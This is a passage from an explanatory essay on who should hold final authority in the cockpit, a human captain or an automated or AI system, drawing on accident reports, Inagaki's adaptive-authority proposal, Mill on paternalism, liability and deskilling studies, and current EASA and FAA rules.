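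An operator's beliefs are the least certain part of any reconstruction, because investigators have to infer them from recorded control movements and speech. BEA considered why the Air France pilot kept applying nose-up inputs after his initial reaction. It largely ruled out a badly adjusted seat, which left five possibilities, including attention fixed on other instruments, an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, and turbulence that disguised the aircraft's response. BEA could not choose between the five even with the recordings and more than a year to study them, and a machine in the cockpit would have had less than a minute.

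Retellings of the Air France 447 accident tend to leave out the uncertainty about what the pilots understood. BEA's report says that neither co-pilot formally identified the stall and leaves open whether they were aware of it, but DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) quotes the chief investigator as saying that they "never understood" they were in one.

Investigators can also disagree about the same recordings. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian final report, attributed the false sensor readings to electrical faults. The American NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by managing the failure under existing procedures. BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian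 analysis of MCAS but objected to the treatment of the crew's performance. National interests may have sharpened the dispute, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is an American company, but BEA's objection suggests that the crew's performance was a legitimate question.

Accident reports are among the few sources in which experts have recorded what pilots probably believed during an emergency, which makes them relevant to training a machine to recognise when a crew is mistaken. However, they would provide only a small number of examples, nearly all from flights that ended in disaster, and the experts disagree about how to label them.

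## Final authority and paternalism

The Superjet and Tupolev accidents suggest giving final authority to the machine, but the two 737 MAX accidents suggest giving it to the crew.

Final authority is both the right and the practical power to make the decision that takes effect. A captain can have one without the other. For example, a captain may be legally free to ignore an alert but afraid to do so because of what will happen if the alert proves correct.

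### The captain decides

US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) make the captain, as pilot in command, "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. International and European rules give the captain final authority in very similar words.

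Pilots' unions want to keep this arrangement as AI enters the cockpit. Jason Ambrosi is president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents more than 79,000 pilots in the United States and Canada. In a statement for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026), he accepted that technology can improve safety but insisted that it will "never be a substitute for the pilots on an aircraft". The article is about a start-up whose system flies a small Cessna with a test pilot on board, so Ambrosi was mainly objecting to replacing pilots. His statement doesn't settle how much a machine may do while two pilots are in their seats.

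The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warns regulators against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

The usual arguments for giving the captain final authority are that the captain knows things no sensor records, will have to answer for the result, and shares the danger. Only the captain's knowledge directly improves the decision. Responsibility and danger give the captain a strong motive to decide well, but they don't help a captain who has misunderstood the situation.

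They also don't restrain someone who intends to crash. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The A320 crashed into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The terrain warnings sounded, but no system on the aircraft could act on them.

Defenders of human authority can reply that deliberate crashes are extremely rare. A machine that could refuse a descent would need a correct map and working sensors on every flight, and its errors might kill more people than it saved. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on error rates that nobody has measured for such a machine. It is also weaker for honest mistakes like the Superjet captain's, which are more common than deliberate crashes.

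The law already limits the captain's freedom in one case. European rules require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. US rules let a crew depart from a controller's clearance to follow one. The advisory therefore takes precedence over the controller's instruction, although the pilots still move the controls.

### Limits that pilots cannot exceed

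Some designers set *hard limits*, which make certain actions impossible. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, raising the nose beyond 30 degrees, or, with the flaps up, loading the wings beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also prevent a stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

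Boeing's 777 and 787 also use fly-by-wire, but with *soft limits*. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, and the control column becomes heavier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. A pilot who uses enough force can exceed either limit.

Supporters of hard limits argue that they let pilots use all of the aircraft's performance without fear of exceeding its limits. When a "pull up" warning sounds, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers hold the wing just short of a stall. In an older aircraft, the pilot has to find that point by feel. The NTSB found that on US Airways 1549 this protection let the captain pull fully back in the last 50 feet without risking a stall, but that the system also reduced the effect of his commands, so the nose rose less than the wing could have allowed.

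A hard limit can be dangerous when the computers have bad data. In 2008, false angle-of-attack readings caused a Qantas A330 to pitch down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar values after take-off from Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed and put the aircraft into a descent that reached about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain stopped the descent by holding the stick back. After consulting the airline's technicians, the crew disabled the protection by switching off part of the air data system. Comparing sensors would have helped on Lion Air 610, but it fails when most of them are wrong in the same way.

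Pilots may also have a reason to exceed a limit. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered at about 5 g, twice the load that an Airbus would have allowed, and landed with a badly damaged tail. Supporters of soft limits cite this as a recovery that a computer might have prevented, while supporters of hard limits reply that the computer would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. Both claims are plausible, and a single recovery can't show whether the crew needed all 5 g.

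Airbus deals with bad data by removing some protections when the computers detect conflicting readings. On Air France 447, the computers withdrew the stall protection when the speed readings failed, so a pilot who was used to the computers preventing a stall now had to avoid one without their help. A crew that relies on a hard limit every day may be least prepared to fly without it in an emergency.

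Neither kind of limit would catch most poor decisions. The fast, high approach in the opening example stays well within all these limits, and so did the Germanwings descent. A hard limit suits an action that competent pilots almost never have a reason to take. A ban on continuing unstable approaches would be much harder to justify, because a crew with smoke in the cabin may be right to land at once.

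### When a person cannot act in time

In *Automation and the cost of authority* (2003) and earlier papers, the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argues that final authority should pass between the person and the machine as the situation changes, rather than always belonging to one of them. His main example is an engine failure during take-off.

Before each take-off, the crew work out a speed called V1. If an engine fails, they should be able to stop on the runway as long as they begin by V1, but after that they should normally continue and climb away on the remaining engine. If V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, an engine failure alert at 80 knots gives the captain 15 seconds to decide whether to stop, while an alert at 132 knots gives 2 seconds.

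The following probabilities are invented. At 132 knots, suppose that a machine that brakes immediately keeps the aircraft on the runway 99 percent of the time. A captain who tries to stop begins by V1 half the time, with the same result, but otherwise begins late and stays on the runway only 80 percent of the time. The captain's overall chance is then

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895

or about 90 percent. At 80 knots, the captain would almost always begin in time, so the machine's speed would give it hardly any advantage. The captain would also have time to notice that the other instruments contradicted the alert. On Inagaki's view, the captain should therefore have authority early in the take-off roll, and the machine should have it shortly before V1.

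Inagaki also wanted to avoid surprising the crew, so he and his colleagues proposed a level of automation in which the machine tells the operator what it is about to do and then does it without waiting for permission. The message can keep a captain from resisting when the machine applies the brakes, although it can't change the decision.

The difficulty is that the machine must determine whether stopping is right. According to the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which the FAA and the industry produced in the early 1990s, only about a quarter of the overruns after rejected take-offs involved any loss of engine thrust. In more than half, the crew began to stop after V1. In many of these cases, stopping at all was the poor decision. To prevent those accidents, a machine would have to keep the crew from stopping, a much greater interference than braking for them.

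Such a refusal could have killed the people on an MD-83 at Willow Run, Michigan, in 2017. The aircraft had already passed V1 when the captain pulled back and found that the nose wouldn't lift. He aborted the takeoff anyway, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, but all 116 people survived. Wind had jammed part of the tail while the aircraft was parked, and nothing in the cockpit had shown this.

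Inagaki's supporters can answer that he wants to transfer authority only in defined cases, and that the captain has often made the decision beforehand. Crews usually agree before take-off which failures they will stop for at high speed, so a machine that brakes for one of those failures is carrying out the captain's plan. This greatly weakens the objection that the machine has taken the captain's authority, at least if the captain can choose whether to arm the system.

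Garmin's Autoland, an automatic recovery system for small aircraft, already works partly like this. It can land the aircraft if the pilot becomes unresponsive, and a conscious pilot can cancel it. In December 2025, it engaged by itself on a King Air that had lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the aircraft's owner, the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks but chose to let the system land near Denver. The landing takes many minutes, so crews have more time to cancel it than they would to cancel an action in the last two seconds before V1.

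### Is it paternalism?

The classic objection to paternalism comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason.

An airline captain who continues a dangerous approach puts passengers, crew and people on the ground at risk. Intervening prevents harm to others, so Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply, even though the intervention may also save the captain. The captain's authority also differs from a private person's liberty because it comes with a job that exists to get other people to their destination safely. The passengers have no reason to want the captain to decide if someone else would decide better.

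Mill's objection applies more fully to a paraglider alone over an empty hillside. If the pilot knows the danger and accepts it, a device that deploys the parachute against their wishes interferes with a choice that is mostly theirs. Other people may still have some claim, since rescuers may have to climb the hill and the pilot may have children.

Mill made an exception for people who don't know the danger. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, he thinks we may pull them back. This doesn't really violate their liberty, because the person "does not desire to fall into the river". Philosophers now call this *soft paternalism*. *Hard paternalism* overrides a choice made knowingly and voluntarily.

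Auto GCAS is close to the bridge case, because an unconscious pilot hasn't chosen to hit the ground. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thinks we should only warn the person and let them decide whether crossing is worth the risk. An alert does this, so it is much easier to defend than automatic recovery when only the operator is in danger. The machine still has trouble distinguishing an operator who hasn't noticed the danger from one who has accepted it.

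On an airliner, protecting the passengers is a good reason to intervene, but only if the machine is right. Suppose that there are two options, one of which is correct, and that the captain and the machine make errors independently. With h and q again as the probabilities that the person and the machine are right, the probability that the machine is right when they disagree is

q(1 − h) ÷ [q(1 − h) + h(1 − q)]

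If the captain is right 99 percent of the time and the machine 95 percent, the machine is right in only about 16 percent of their disagreements. On a dark night over featureless ground, where the same captain might be right only 70 percent of the time, the machine would be right in about 89 percent of disagreements. The better judge can therefore change with the situation, which supports Inagaki's view that neither side should always have authority. The stakes also matter, because one of the two errors may be much more dangerous.

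The formula leaves out information that only the captain or only the machine has. Suppose the cabin crew have told the captain about a fire, and the machine has detected only that the approach is too fast. Its 95 percent accuracy on ordinary approaches is then almost irrelevant, because it lacks the most important fact. The captain can also lack a vital fact, as happened on the Tupolev. When the two disagree, the best response is to share the missing fact if there is time. For each kind of emergency that leaves no time, the designer has to decide beforehand whether the captain or the machine usually has more complete information.

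### Blame for overriding an alert

A captain may keep the legal right to override an alert but become afraid to use it. The best evidence for this kind of pressure comes from medicine. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

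| What the AI had done | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| Found it | 73% | 79% |

People blamed the radiologist more when the AI had caught the error, even though the radiologist had made the same error in both rows. The effect tended to shrink when the researchers told participants how often the AI was wrong. The participants read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case together. The study also didn't test whether fear of blame changes what radiologists do.

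If captains face similar blame, an alert can put pressure on them out of proportion to its accuracy. Suppose an alert to go around is right only 9 percent of the time. A captain who overrides it and overruns the runway may lose their career, while one who goes around unnecessarily loses a few minutes and can cite the alert in their defence if the go-around goes badly. It is then in the captain's interest to follow every alert, even when their own judgement is better. Some of this pressure is useful, because overruns are worse than most needless go-arounds. It becomes harmful when fear of blame is much greater than the difference in danger.

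In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Air France 447 is one of her examples. Her evidence comes from case studies, which show how this can happen but not how often.

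### Logs and discipline

A machine that watches for poor decisions will probably record each alert and the operator's response. Designers need these records. In an air traffic control example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), developers analyse which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected in order to find the AI's errors and retrain it. But a manager could use the same records to see which controllers reject the most recommendations.

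The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that regulators must protect pilots' data from "punitive use". Airlines already collect a great deal of flight data. US rules generally bar the FAA from using data from approved monitoring programmes to punish pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts. These rules restrict the FAA, but how an airline may use the data depends mainly on its own policy and its agreements with the pilots' union.

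There is little public evidence that airlines discipline pilots over their responses to alerts, and the union's demand shows only that it is concerned about this. The evidence from driving is better. Lauren Kaori Gurley reported in Vice in 2021 that AI cameras in Amazon delivery vans recorded safety violations that affected drivers' scores and bonuses. Drivers told her that the cameras recorded violations against them when another car cut in front of them. She interviewed only a small number of drivers, so her report can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that an employer can use an alert both to assist workers and to punish them.

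A simple protection would be to remove names from the log and give it to safety staff who can't discipline anyone. Investigators would still need the full record after an accident. Reviewing accepted alerts as closely as rejected ones would also help, because otherwise a pilot who follows bad advice would never have to explain that decision.

### Habitual deference

Even operators who aren't afraid can give up authority, because following an aid that is usually right becomes a habit, as in the automation bias experiments. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. The group drew on accident reports, incident reports and observations of normal flights. Its evidence mostly concerns autopilots and flight computers rather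 than alerts, and doesn't show how often pilots deferred to a machine against their better judgement.

Crews are supposed to defer to TCAS, yet many of those in the European radar study did not fully comply. Putting an authoritative machine in the cockpit therefore doesn't inevitably make crews defer to it. Deference probably grows faster with a system that gives advice many times a day than with one that a pilot rarely hears.

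### Lost skill

An operator who has lost the skill to do a task can't use the right to take it over. In a survey by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation (1998), 43 percent of pilots thought their manual flying had declined since they began flying highly automated aircraft. The survey measured opinions, and pilots may misjudge their own ability in either direction.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots need these skills to judge whether an alert is wrong. The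 sample was small, and the researchers couldn't compare the same pilots before and after years of automation.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, is the most widely discussed recent evidence. It covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

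The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors used to the AI became less attentive when it was off. If so, the loss appeared within three months.

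The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived. The table shows that the doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with the AI, the doctors found fewer adenomas than they had before it arrived. Either the AI didn't make up for their lost skill, or detection fell in both groups because of workload or differences between the patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but couldn't rule out these explanations. A stronger study would randomly choose which doctors received the AI and then test all of them without it.

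The result also applies better to some cockpit systems than to others. The polyp detector searches alongside the doctor throughout every examination, so the doctor can gradually leave the searching to it. A pilot who hears a terrain warning once in a career has little opportunity to rely on it and stop practising. Skill loss is a greater danger with an assistant that comments on every approach, and an airline could respond by having crews regularly fly in a simulator with it switched off.

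Aviation workers share the concern. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. They rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. Respondents worried that people's knowledge and skills would decline if AI took over some of their tasks. The respondents worked in various aviation jobs, so the figures don't represent pilots alone, and rating a hypothetical system is different from using one.

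### What regulators require in late 2026

EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much authority they leave to the person. The table combines the levels in its roadmap with the finer divisions in its concept papers.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or a decision | Full |
| 2A | Acts as the person directs | Full |
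| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the person can override it | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and the person cannot override it | None |

An AI system that told a crew to go around would be at Level 1 because the crew would still have to act. One that flew the go-around by itself would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on how far the crew could supervise and stop it. The European Cockpit Association's position would rule out Level 2B and above, at least for now.

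In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a "clear and workable human role", including arrangements for alerting, override and recovery. It says that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. For example, it would be unrealistic to expect a crew to use an override button if they had only two seconds to find it.

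These expectations are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft concept paper on Level 3 systems and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft considers operations in which the person is remote or absent, so the agency is at least exploring systems that the unions oppose.

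EASA's proposal would also limit how a machine models its operator. The agency told Halldale that it wouldn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in service. Designers would have to train a human policy beforehand and update it through a controlled process. A system could probably still estimate during a flight whether the crew had noticed their height, since that applies a fixed model to new evidence. But it couldn't keep revising its model of a particular captain's skill from one flight to the next.

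The FAA has no dedicated AI rule for the cockpit either. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan to develop approval methods within the existing regulations. Those regulations already require that each pilot be able to disconnect an autopilot quickly and that the autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot overpowers it. An AI system that performed autopilot functions would presumably have to meet the same requirements. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats automation as a property of specific tasks rather than of the whole aircraft, which suits Inagaki's case-by-case assignment of authority. It is still uncertain how to certify AI systems, according to the FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026).

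Under the roadmap, AI can have some control over specific flight functions, but it "cannot be a copilot" and isn't accountable for anything. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the FAA expects the system's designer to become responsible for it. Section 91.3 still makes the captain directly responsible for the whole flight. If a machine brakes shortly before V1 and the aircraft runs off the runway, the designer and the captain could each cite a text that makes the other responsible. A guide from the standards body ASTM, updated in July 2026, describes an analysis that can help establish whether an agent's authority matches its responsibilities. In the take-off example, the two wouldn't match for a captain who was responsible for the flight but couldn't have stopped the machine from braking.
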